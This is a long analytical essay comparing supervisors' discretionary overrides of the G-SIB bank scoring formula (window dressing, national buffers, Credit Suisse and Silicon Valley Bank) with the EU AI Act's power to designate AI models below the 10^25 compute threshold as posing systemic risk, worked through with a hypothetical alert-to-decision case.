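An override normally needs evidence that the formula has misjudged a particular bank. The French decisions relied instead on an alternative score. The case for using that score applies to every bank in the banking union, and anyone with the data could repeat the calculation for BNP Paribas. The ACPR justified both declared overrides with the same sentence. The only exceptional feature of BNP Paribas it could have cited in 2023 or 2025 was that a bucket boundary fell between the bank's two scores.

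This looks like the wrong use of the power under the Committee's first principle, because an objection that applies to a whole group of banks should be handled by changing the method. The power has also produced the same result for the same bank in at least three of five years, which a power meant for exceptional cases should not do.

There are still good reasons to call the decisions judgment. Under European law an authority "may" move a bank to a lower bucket, so the ACPR had a choice. The Basel Committee had also exercised judgment in 2022, when it weighed how much the banking union reduces the damage from a bank's failure. The four principles do not require supervisors to reconsider such a question for every bank every year, and deciding it once, jointly, makes it harder for a home supervisor to favour its own bank. The result is also easier to verify than most supervisory opinions, as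 the fourth principle requires.

This defence shows that the overrides were legitimate, but it also implies that supervisors exercised most of their judgment in the 2022 review. The ACPR then only had to compare BNP Paribas's banking-union score with 330. The overrides are therefore poor evidence that supervisors are willing to contradict a formula, since the ACPR was following a second formula and other supervisors had already agreed to the result. Without the overrides, the record consists of nine additions, the last in 2017.

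The 2026 decision could change that assessment. If the alternative score was 330 or more, the ACPR followed the second formula in every year for which both scores are known. If it was 325, the ACPR had the usual grounds for a lower bucket and chose not to act on them, which would be the clearest sign so far that it was using its own discretion.

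## Problems that supervisors met by other means

Supervisors have doubted the formula's results more often than the short list of overrides suggests. They usually responded by changing the rules for every bank or by setting extra requirements under national law. The bank failures of 2023 are a harder case because the authorities acted only after the damage had begun.

### The cap on substitutability

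By 2013 the Basel Committee had scored banks on year-end data for 2009 to 2011. It found that the substitutability category had too much influence on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody. A few banks provide much of these services worldwide, so a bank's share of them can be far larger than its share of total exposures.

Suppose a bank has 16% of the sample's assets under custody, 12% of payments and 5% of underwriting. Under the 2013 weights, each counts for a third of the category score, which would be 1,100 and add 220 points to the bank's overall score. With the cap of 500, the category adds 100 points. The difference of 120 points is wider than a bucket.

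The home supervisor of such a bank could have proposed an override to lower its bucket. It would have needed a stronger justification than usual and would have had to justify the override again every year. The same argument would have applied to a whole group of banks, so the supervisor would have struggled to call the case exceptional. There is no public sign that any supervisor tried. Little was at stake yet, because the first buffers depended on the 2014 list.

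The cap settled the matter for all banks in one published decision. It also left other banks' scores unchanged, because the sample totals stayed the same. But once a bank's category score reaches 500, further growth in custody or payments adds nothing to that category, even though customers may find such a bank the hardest to replace. The Basel Committee meant to reconsider the cap in its first three-year review and thought that other revisions might make it unnecessary, but the cap is still in force.

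### Shrinking at year-end

Window dressing is possible because most of the figures behind the score describe a single day. Over-the-counter derivatives are well suited to it because banks can cancel offsetting contracts or delay new ones until January. A bank that held 10% of the sample's derivatives at the end of 2024 would have lowered its overall score by about 12 points if it had cut a fifth of them, or about €14 trillion of face value. Near a bucket boundary, that can lower the bank's capital requirement by half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets.

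By 2023, several studies had found signs that banks were lowering their year-end figures to reduce their scores. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) summarise them in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*. Garcia and colleagues compared European banks' year-end scores with estimates from neighbouring quarters and concluded that lower year-end figures had reduced the requirements of up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and that three banks had avoided designation altogether. Bassi and colleagues studied daily trades in repurchase agreements, which are short-term loans secured by securities. They found that G-SIBs close to a boundary cut the volumes that counted toward their score in the last four days of the year, while other G-SIBs did not. Their sample had only six G-SIBs, three in each group.

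Naylor and colleagues had much better data. They used confidential quarterly figures from 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions. Together, these banks held 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. The table shows how much the banks' derivatives fell at year-end, on average, compared with the quarters before and after. It covers the period since 2016, when the buffers began to apply.

| Group | Banks | Average year-end fall |
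|---|---|---|
| All banks | 70 | 9% |
| Banks with large trading books | 36 | 14% |
| Of those, banks whose G-SIB buffer is at least as high as their domestic one | 17 | 18% |
| Of those, banks typically just below a boundary | 10 | 22% |

Markets slow down in late December and other rules also use year-end figures, so these averages do not prove that the G-SIB rules caused the falls. The study therefore compared two groups of banks before and after 2016. The first group was 15 banks that were usually no more than 40 points below a boundary, and the second was 55 banks that were above a boundary or further away. Before 2016, derivatives fell by about 5% at year-end in both groups. Afterwards the falls in the first group grew, reaching more than 20% in 2019, while those in the second hardly changed.

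After controls for size, business model, capital and country, the first group's extra fall was 8 percentage points. These banks held €351 trillion of derivatives, so the effect was about €30 trillion. That was 5% of the global total and roughly half of the year-end contraction. In a shorter brief from July 2024, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz gave a range of 3% to 5%.

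These figures may overstate the effect. The formula printed in the study adds the fall from September to December to the rise from December to March, and divides the sum by the average of the September and March levels. A bank whose derivatives went from 100 to 90 and back to 100 would register 20%, although they fell by only 10%. The study describes its results as simple percentage falls, so the formula may be a misprint. If the calculations did use it, the true effect is about half as large. The result for repurchase agreements was only marginally significant.

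Banks just above a boundary shrank less than banks just below one, although a small cut could have moved them down a bucket. Naylor and colleagues suggest that these banks may expect supervisors to move them back up, and that supervisors may already have done this to some of them. That would be important if true, because the public record has no case of a supervisor moving a listed bank to a higher bucket. Naylor and colleagues may have been thinking of banks like Nordea, which apparently stayed on the list despite a score below the cut-off. Banks above a boundary may also find the necessary cut too expensive.

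#### The 2024 proposal and the industry's reply

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed to replace year-end figures with averages over the year. It preferred daily averages but also asked about monthly and quarterly ones. The measures of payments, underwriting and trading volume would not change, because banks already report those as full-year totals. The new method would start with the end-2026 exercise, after a transition in 2026 with banks reporting both kinds of figures.

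For that transition, the Basel Committee expected supervisors to use their judgment whenever a bank's year-end and average figures differed materially. This departed from its usual position that overrides should be rare. The Committee treated judgment as a temporary substitute for a rule not yet in force, and gave supervisors a standard piece of evidence to rely on.

The Financial Services Forum replied in June 2024 that the evidence was weak. It pointed out that the study had found a firm effect for only one of the 13 indicators, and only in three of the six years from 2016 to 2021. It also compared the actual scores of the eight American G-SIBs from 2017 to 2022 with scores based on an average of four quarters. The actual scores were eight points lower on average, ranging from 18 points lower in 2022 to eight points higher in 2020.

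Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The study tested only derivatives and repurchase agreements, so it provides no evidence either way about most of the other indicators. The Forum also argued that the findings do not apply to American banks, which mainly have to worry about the second American score, but the study used that score to measure how close those banks were to a boundary. The four-quarter average includes the year-end figure, and when that figure is compared with only the other three quarters, the gap is about 11 points.

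The Forum had a stronger argument about cost, because some securities have no daily market price and banks depend on outside dealers to value them. It proposed monthly averages for most indicators and much narrower buckets, so that crossing a boundary would add perhaps 0.1 percentage points to a bank's capital requirement instead of 0.5. Narrower buckets would reduce the incentive to stay below a boundary, whereas averaging makes that incentive harder to act on.

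The Basel Committee still used year-end data for the 2025 assessment, more than a year and a half after the proposal. Meanwhile, Pliszka and Schlam had found another pattern that they took as a sign of window-dressing (*Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*).

Supervisors could have used an override throughout. A supervisor with quarterly figures could have shown that a bank was more important than its year-end score implied, and this evidence would have concerned the impact of a failure and been easy to verify. If Garcia and colleagues are right, up to 13 banks were candidates, but nobody is known to have proposed an override on these grounds. Doing so would have singled out the supervisor's own bank for a practice that was common elsewhere. A general rule avoids this unfairness. It also protects banks that do not shrink at year-end, whose scores rise when other banks shrink. Its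 main disadvantage was the delay, during which banks could continue to shrink at year-end.

### Extra requirements under national law

A home authority that wants more capital than the Basel minimum can impose the extra requirement itself, without having to persuade the Committee.

#### The second American score

The United States has done this since 2015 through its second scoring method, under which American G-SIBs usually face higher buffers. Unlike the Basel formula, method 2 counts short-term wholesale funding. It also scales a bank's figures differently. The Basel Committee had planned to keep the sample totals fixed for three years to give banks a stable target. It dropped the plan in 2013 because it could not remove the effect of exchange rates and feared sudden jumps whenever it updated the totals. The Federal Reserve nevertheless chose fixed coefficients for method 2, based on the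 totals for 2012 and 2013, so that an American bank's score would depend only on its own business.

The drawback of fixed coefficients appeared after 2019. Banks grew along with prices and the economy, and all of that growth raised their scores as if they had become more important. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the eight banks' combined method 2 scores rose by 18%, while their scores under the Basel formula fell by 3%.

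In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed five changes:

- It would divide the coefficients by 1.2, to offset the gap between the two scores since 2019, and then adjust them each year for growth in the American economy, including inflation.
- It would measure short-term wholesale funding as an amount instead of a share of risk-weighted assets, and reduce its weight from about 30% of the score to 20%.
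- It would use daily or monthly averages for several indicators, which would reduce the incentive to shrink at year-end.
- It would make the bands of scores narrower, so that a small change in score has a smaller effect on the buffer.
- It would improve the definitions of several indicators.

As a rough example of the effect of the first two changes, suppose a bank has a method 2 score of 600, with 180 points from wholesale funding and 420 from the other categories. Dividing the 420 by 1.2 gives 350. If funding then makes up 20% of the total, the new score is about 438. On the current bands, the buffer would fall from 3.0% to 2.5%.

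The proposal shows a weakness of national requirements. The Federal Reserve can lower this one as far as the Basel minimum after a domestic public consultation, without the agreement of foreign supervisors. The Federal Reserve has a reasonable technical argument for correcting the drift, but the correction assumes that a bank that grows in line with the economy does not become more dangerous, and a larger bank may still be harder to wind up.

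#### Domestic buffers and bank-specific requirements

Other countries use different tools. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026), written for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, covers the requirements of all 29 G-SIBs at the end of 2025. The table uses the paper's averages and counts only Common Equity Tier 1, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The last column also includes the minimum and the general buffers that apply to other banks.

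| Home of the banks | Basel G-SIB buffer | National extra for systemic risk | Bank-specific requirement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking union | 1.16 | 0.29 | 1.17 | 10.34 |
| Canada | 1.00 | None | None | 8.03 |
| China | 1.45 | None | None | 8.95 |
| Japan | 1.20 | None | None | 8.34 |
| Switzerland | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.14 | 10.63 |
| United Kingdom | 1.69 | None | 1.86 | 11.29 |
| United States | 1.81 | 1.34 | 0.39 | 10.54 |

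The banking union figure in the third column consists of a buffer for systemic risks that other rules miss and the amount by which some banks' domestic buffers exceed their G-SIB buffers. The American figure in the fourth column is the amount by which the buffer based on stress tests exceeds the usual 2.5%.

Bank-specific requirements come from Pillar 2 of the Basel rules, the supervisor's review of an individual bank. They can cover risks such as heavy lending to a few borrowers, losses when interest rates rise, or a poor business strategy. These are mostly reasons why a bank might fail, and supervisors are not allowed to base an override on such reasons. A British supervisor who worries about a G-SIB's risk management can therefore use Pillar 2 instead. On average, Pillar 2 already adds more to the requirements of British G-SIBs than the Basel buffer does.

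Some national tools are not formally binding. At the end of 2025, Canada expected its largest banks to hold another 3.5%, and it lowered this to 3% in June 2026. Japan sets no explicit bank-specific figure but discusses its expectations with banks.

Countries also differ in how they calculate risk-weighted assets, so the percentages do not show which country is strictest. Risk-weighted assets came to 45% of total assets at American G-SIBs but only 26% at British ones. The average requirement is therefore about 4.7% of total assets in the United States and 3.0% in the United Kingdom, although the British percentage in the table is higher. The gap may partly reflect riskier assets at American banks and partly stricter American limits on banks' own risk models.

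A home supervisor could have proposed a higher bucket instead of setting a national requirement, with only the ordinary burden of proof, but no such proposal is known. National requirements are faster, can be any size and can reflect the risk of failure. They are also harder to compare and sometimes secret, as with the non-binding guidance for individual banks that European supervisors do not publish. National requirements also give a foreign supervisor no say over the parent bank, so a host supervisor that considers a group's capital too low must still use the Basel procedure or settle for rules on the local subsidiary.

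### The failures of 2023

On 10 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies with about $209 billion of assets, failed after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Nine days later the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse was a G-SIB in bucket 1, while Silicon Valley Bank was not a G-SIB.

#### Credit Suisse

A supervisor could lawfully have proposed a higher bucket for Credit Suisse only by showing that its failure would do more damage than its score implied. The best-known evidence against the bank was its repeated scandals, large trading losses and departing customers. These problems made failure more likely, so they could not have supported an override. The bank was also shrinking, which would tend to lower its score.

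An override would probably not have raised the bank's risk-weighted requirement anyway. Switzerland requires its G-SIBs to hold buffers of 5.5% in Common Equity Tier 1 on top of the minimum. This figure includes the general conservation buffer of 2.5% and the Basel G-SIB buffer, and a Swiss requirement makes up the rest:

```
bucket 1:  2.5% + 1.0% + Swiss remainder of 2.0% = 5.5%
bucket 2:  2.5% + 1.5% + Swiss remainder of 1.5% = 5.5%
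bucket 3:  2.5% + 2.0% + Swiss remainder of 1.0% = 5.5%
```

Only moving the bank to the empty bucket 5, with its 3.5% buffer, would have exceeded the Swiss total. More capital might not have saved the bank, which still reported a Common Equity Tier 1 ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, after customers had withdrawn more than 100 billion francs in three months.

The official Swiss reviews focused on national powers. In December 2023 FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, reported that it had intervened repeatedly, and asked for the power to impose fines and for rules that hold senior managers responsible. A year later, a parliamentary inquiry criticised FINMA for granting relief from capital rules in 2017. That relief was also a use of supervisory discretion, but it was granted under Swiss law and made a requirement easier to meet.

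There is no public evidence that anyone proposed an override for Credit Suisse. The takeover by UBS kept Credit Suisse's services running, which a higher bucket could not have guaranteed, but it left Switzerland with a single, larger G-SIB. UBS was in bucket 2 by the end of 2025.

#### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank is the more awkward case for the formula, because its failure did spread. On 12 March 2023 the American authorities invoked a systemic risk exception to protect all its depositors, including those above the insurance limit. Yet its exposures of about €200 billion imply a size score of less than 20 points. To add the bank to the list, a supervisor would probably have had to argue that the formula had scored it more than 100 points too low.

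American law made such a proposal even less likely. The Federal Reserve generally requires the Basel calculation only from banks with at least $250 billion of assets or large amounts of certain risky business. Silicon Valley Bank met neither condition, so it did not have to calculate a score. The American G-SIB rule also appears to have no step for supervisory judgment.

One ancillary indicator, the wholesale funding ratio, would have revealed that the bank depended on large deposits from technology companies for much of its funding. It would not have shown that depositors elsewhere would also run, fearing similar losses on bonds at their own banks, because no indicator measures how closely one bank resembles others.

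If the bank had become a G-SIB, the 1% buffer would have required at most about $2 billion of capital, since its risk-weighted assets were smaller than its total assets, while its unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion. The other consequences of G-SIB status would have mattered more, especially stricter liquidity rules and closer supervision, but they could have helped only if the authorities had designated the bank well before 2023.

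The Federal Reserve could also have applied stricter standards to Silicon Valley Bank without claiming that the bank was important to the global financial system. Congress had raised the general threshold for those standards to $250 billion in assets in 2018, but the Federal Reserve kept the power to apply them to banks with at least $100 billion in certain circumstances.

In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve accepted that a bank can cause systemic harm through contagion even if it is not extremely large or closely connected to others. It recommended stronger standards for a broader group of banks rather than adding individual banks to the G-SIB list. In its October 2023 review, the FSB also warned that banks outside the list can be systemically significant when they fail.

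Nobody is known to have proposed adding Silicon Valley Bank to the list. The emergency guarantee protected its depositors within days, without anyone having to predict which bank would fail. But it cost the deposit insurance fund billions of dollars and rewarded depositors who had ignored the limit on insurance. Designating the bank early could have reduced both problems, if a supervisor had recognised the danger while the bank still looked healthy.

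## Discretionary designation of AI models below a compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a power over AI models that resembles the one bank supervisors have over the G-SIB list. A model normally comes under stricter rules if its training took more than a set amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model that took less, because of what the model can do or how widely businesses and the public use it.

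The Act calls the models under these stricter rules "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can handle many tasks, and its provider is the company that puts it on the market. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties, such as notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents.

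### Training compute as a yardstick

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them by running enormous amounts of text through the model. The work consists of simple sums and multiplications, known as floating point operations, and training compute is the total number of them. Engineers often estimate it with a rule of thumb, in which a token is a word or part of a word:

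```
compute to train a model  ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data
compute to run a model    ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens read or written
```

The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations. If 10,000 chips each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, they need about 29 days to get there.

Regulators like compute as a measure because a provider can calculate it in advance from its own plans, while capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only once it is on the market. The recital calls compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

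The count covers all the compute a provider uses before release to make the model more capable, including compute for generating synthetic data (training text written by another model) and for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). For a hypothetical model with 60 billion parameters, trained partly on text written by a model with 200 billion parameters, the count would include both the compute used to train the smaller model and the compute used to generate that text.

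| Activity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 11 trillion tokens | 6 × 60 billion × 11 trillion | 3.96 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing 1 trillion tokens of synthetic data | 2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion | 0.40 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | The provider's own figure | 0.64 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 5.00 × 10²⁴ |

The model used half the threshold amount, so the law does not presume that it poses systemic risk.

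### Where compute and capability come apart

Better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A level of ability that took 10²⁵ operations in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in August 2026. The hypothetical model, trained with twice that amount, would be more capable than a model that had only just reached the threshold two years earlier.

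A model can come close to the best of its time in an important field while staying well below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed with R1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, having made it by training its V3 model further to reason at length before answering. V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The European count for R1 would be higher because it includes the further training, but the figure would have to triple to reach the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did about as well on competition mathematics as o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. The comparison covers only some kinds of task, and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so the case does not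 show how much less compute DeepSeek needed.

R1 also illustrates a second problem: a model can become more capable by using more computation when it answers. The hypothetical model needs about 1.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A short answer of 500 tokens takes 6 × 10¹³ operations, and an answer that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as many. If the longer reasoning solves harder problems, the model's capability depends on how much computation its user pays for, while its training compute is 5 × 10²⁴ operations in both cases.

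The threshold is still useful. A model trained with a thousandth of the threshold compute is very unlikely to rival the best general-purpose models, so a regulator can exclude it without testing it. The power to designate matters most for models not far below the threshold, where compute is least informative because a difference in training methods can outweigh a difference in compute.

### The presumption and the rebuttal

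Current law offers two ways for a model to acquire systemic-risk status. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates the amendments in force since 27 July 2026, a model has that status in either of these cases:

- It has high-impact capabilities, as measured by suitable technical tools, including benchmarks (point a).
- The Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact (point b).

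The threshold belongs to point (a). When training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, which Recital 111 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Compute is therefore only evidence that a model meets the legal test. A model below the threshold could still meet point (a) through its capabilities alone, and its provider would then have to notify the Commission. Few providers are likely to report that such a model matches the most advanced ones when doing so brings extra duties.

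Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes clear that it will. The provider can attach arguments that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary, reports that a rebuttal must rest on the model's capabilities, so a promise to sell the model only to a few careful customers would presumably fail.

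Rebuttals could become easier over time because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, which keep improving, while the threshold stays fixed. A provider that trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations may be able to show that the model is far behind the most advanced ones. If many providers could show this, the cases would no longer be exceptional, and raising the threshold would be the better remedy.

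### Who can start a designation

Only the Commission can designate a model. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of independent experts appointed by the Commission. It sends its alerts to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert has to set out the facts and reasons, but suspicion is a low standard, which suits experts who may have had little access to the model.

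The vote is the harder requirement. An alert needs at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the rules the Commission adopted for the panel. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. Because the majority is of all members, not just those voting, abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting against.

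Others can bring a model to the Commission's attention, but they have no formal right to an answer about its status. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows two ways to do this. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can ask the Commission to use its investigative powers. Companies that build their own products on a model can complain that its provider has broken the rules. If a request or complaint persuades the Commission that a model deserves designation, the Commission can designate it on its own initiative.

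| Step | Who starts it | What has to be shown | Who bears the burden | Means of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification above 10²⁵ operations | Provider, by notifying | Training compute exceeds the threshold | Nobody has to prove capability, because the law presumes it | Rebuttal with the notification |
| Rebuttal | Provider | The model exceptionally poses no systemic risk | Provider | Court action |
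| Designation of a model that the provider failed to notify | Commission | The model presents systemic risks | Commission | Court action |
| Designation under Annex XIII | Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert | Capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities | Commission | Court action, and a request for reassessment after six months |

The column on the burden of proof is partly inferred. The Act expressly places the burden on a provider that wants to escape the presumption, but it does not state how strong the Commission's evidence for a designation must be. It also allows rebuttal only in exceptional cases, but sets no such limit on designation.

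Article 52 provides for designation after an alert about a concrete risk, but does not mention the other ground for an alert, that a model meets the conditions of Article 51. The gap probably matters little, since the Commission could treat an alert on that ground as information and designate the model on its own initiative. The preamble also supports a broad reading. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes alerts as a way to make the AI Office aware of models that should possibly have systemic-risk status.

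An alert is probably more valuable as a way to get evidence than as permission to designate. Article 92 lets the AI Office demand access to a model and test it, but when the purpose is to investigate systemic risks, it refers only to models that already have systemic-risk status. A provider below the threshold could object that its model has no such status. After an alert, Article 90 allows the Commission to use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which would be a good answer to that objection. Without an alert, the Commission might have to rely on public tests, the provider's documentation and whatever else the provider volunteers.

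### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists seven criteria the Commission must take into account. The list in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* has the same wording as the amended Act, so the amendments of July 2026 did not change it. The table applies the criteria to the hypothetical model, with some further invented facts.

| Criterion | Hypothetical model |
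|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | 60 billion |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | 11 trillion tokens, plus fine-tuning data |
| (c) Training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time or energy | 5 × 10²⁴ operations |
| (d) Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Reads text, code and images, and writes text and code |
| (e) Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Near the best models at finding software flaws, and can work for hours with a web browser and a command line |
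| (f) Reach in the internal market | 14,000 registered business users in the EU |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | 3 million |

The first three criteria add little in a case like this. By the rule of thumb, parameters and data together determine most of the training compute, so all three reflect the same modest scale. The argument for designation has to rest mainly on the other four criteria.

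Criterion (e) is the most promising because it can capture what a model does with tools and extra computation during use. The European Commission has written, in its answers to common questions about the Act, that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is designated. The Commission was discussing AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text.

Under criterion (f), the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Since Article 51 allows designation for equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, a widely used model could in principle qualify even if it were technically unremarkable. But reaching 10,000 users does not by itself change a model's status, because the Commission still has to weigh the criteria and decide. The figure is also hard to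 apply to models that anyone can download, since a company that runs a copy on its own computers may never register with the provider.

The Annex gives the criteria no weights, and the preamble calls for an overall assessment. The most important uncertainty is which models a designated model's capabilities must be equivalent to. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but it also says designation is for models equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold". These two tests led to roughly the same result when a model trained with 10²⁵ operations was among the most advanced, but they diverge as training methods improve. The hypothetical model would have to match the most advanced models at the time to qualify under the first test, whereas under the second it might qualify by matching an old model that barely crossed the threshold, as might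 dozens of others.

### From alert to decision

Suppose the provider releases this model in January 2027 and does not notify the Commission, because it believes the model is well behind the leading models. In February, outside researchers report that the model finds serious flaws in widely used software when it can reason for a long time. Several members of the scientific panel begin to draft an alert, which they may do at any time according to Springlex's *Article 7 Performance of tasks and preparation of documents*.

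The members have the published results but not the provider's own tests. They ask the Commission to request those tests, which Article 91 allows if the panel substantiates its request and needs the information for its tasks. The provider supplies most of the material in March. It shows that the model solves 22% of a set of difficult security problems when it reasons for 500 tokens and 71% when it reasons for 50,000. The best model available solves 78%.

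In April, 34 of the 60 members vote for the alert. They cite both grounds: the model may meet the conditions in Article 51, and the flaws affect software that hospitals in several member states use. The AI Office informs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented, and opens a structured dialogue with the provider. It then asks for access to the model and repeats the security tests. If the provider refused access, it could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

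Before the Commission decides, the provider gives its side of the case:

- The model is close to the best in only one field and clearly behind in biology, law and general knowledge.
- Hardly any customers pay for 50,000 tokens of reasoning.
- Filters block most requests to attack software.
- Many of the 14,000 business users tried the model once and never returned.

The first argument is the strongest, because the Act is about general-purpose models and under Recital 111 its tests should predict generality as well as risk. The others are weaker. A capability exists even if few customers use it, and an attacker would have good reason to pay for it. The filters affect how dangerous the product is, but a provider can change them and an attacker may get around them. The fourth argument could weaken the evidence of reach, although the criterion counts businesses based on access rather than daily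 use.

The Commission could reasonably decide either way. If it takes "equivalent" to mean close to the most advanced models in all respects, it should not designate the model. If it gives most weight to autonomy and to one dangerous field, it has sufficient grounds to designate it. The alert does not bind the Commission, since Article 52 provides only that it "may" designate, and the article sets no deadline for a decision. If the Commission does nothing, the Act does not require it to publish the alert or explain why it did not act.

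### Challenge, reassessment and the public list

If the Commission designates the model on 1 July 2027, the provider can ask the EU courts to annul the decision, normally within two months. It can argue that the Commission misread the criteria, got the facts wrong or denied it a fair hearing. Article 94 of the Act also gives providers the procedural safeguards in the EU's market surveillance regulation.

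The provider can also request a reassessment from 1 January 2028, six months after the decision, if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. An error in the original tests is not a new reason, so the provider has to challenge it in court. New reasons could include a change to the model or, probably, progress in other models. If the best models solve 95% of the security problems by January, the provider can argue that its model's 71% is no longer close to the best. The Commission has to take the request into account but does not have to reopen the case. If it reassesses the model and confirms the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before making a new request.

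Article 52 grants this right to providers whose models the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. It does not explicitly extend the right to providers who failed to rebut the presumption for a model above the threshold, or to those whose models the Commission designated because they had not notified it. These providers could still send the Commission new evidence, but the article does not require the Commission to consider their requests.

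The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act does not require the list to show how a model qualified. To tell whether the Commission had used its discretion, an outsider might therefore have to estimate a listed model's training compute and check whether it was below 10²⁵, much as outsiders have to compare banks' scores with their published buckets. This would be harder for AI models than for banks, because AI providers do not have to publish training compute. An accepted rebuttal could be harder still to detect, since the model would not be on the list.

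### Changing the threshold instead

The Commission can also change the threshold for all models. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, through a delegated act, which is a rule the Commission adopts under powers granted by the legislature. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. Designating a single model is quicker in principle because it does not require this review by Parliament and the Council.

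The Act gives reasons for both lowering and raising the threshold. Training has become more efficient, so models can reach the same abilities with less compute, which supports lowering it. But in its published answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission described the aim as singling out the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold as those models grow. A higher threshold would free more ordinary models from the stricter rules, but it would also leave a wider range below it in which an efficient model could be dangerous. The Commission would then depend more on designation. It has also mentioned that it could add other thresholds, which might reduce the problem if one of them measured something other than training compute.

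California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act does not let officials designate individual models or developers that fall below its thresholds. As signed in September 2025, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes. An official worried about a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could only argue for a lower threshold, which would apply to every developer.

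### The record to December 2026

The European procedure is very new, and its parts came into force at different times.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The rules on classification and designation began to apply |
| By 2 June 2026 | The Commission had appointed the scientific panel |
| 2 August 2026 | Alerts, information requests, model evaluations and fines for providers became possible |
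| 2 August 2027 | Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have to comply with their obligations |

For the first year, the Commission could designate a model but could not use the Act's powers to demand information about it, test it or fine its provider. For most of that year, it also had no panel to warn it. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported the panel's appointment on 2 June 2026. By early December 2026, the full procedure had been available for only four months.

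The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 experts, most of whom work in academia. They serve renewable 24-month terms, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, the ability to monitor models, and recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI). Any of these three subjects could lead to an alert about a concrete risk.

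The Commission's page, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not mention an alert. This is only weak evidence that the panel has not issued one, because the panel sends alerts through a secure channel, its members have signed declarations of confidentiality, and the Act does not require publication. The page also does not cover the Commission's own decisions, so it does not show whether the Commission has designated a model below the threshold or accepted a rebuttal. Even if the Commission had made no such decisions by December 2026, that would reveal little about its willingness to make them, because they can take months. In the hypothetical case, about five months passed between the researchers' report in February and the Commission's decision in July, even though the provider supplied most of the test results within weeks.

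## Why overrides are rare, and which reasons apply to AI

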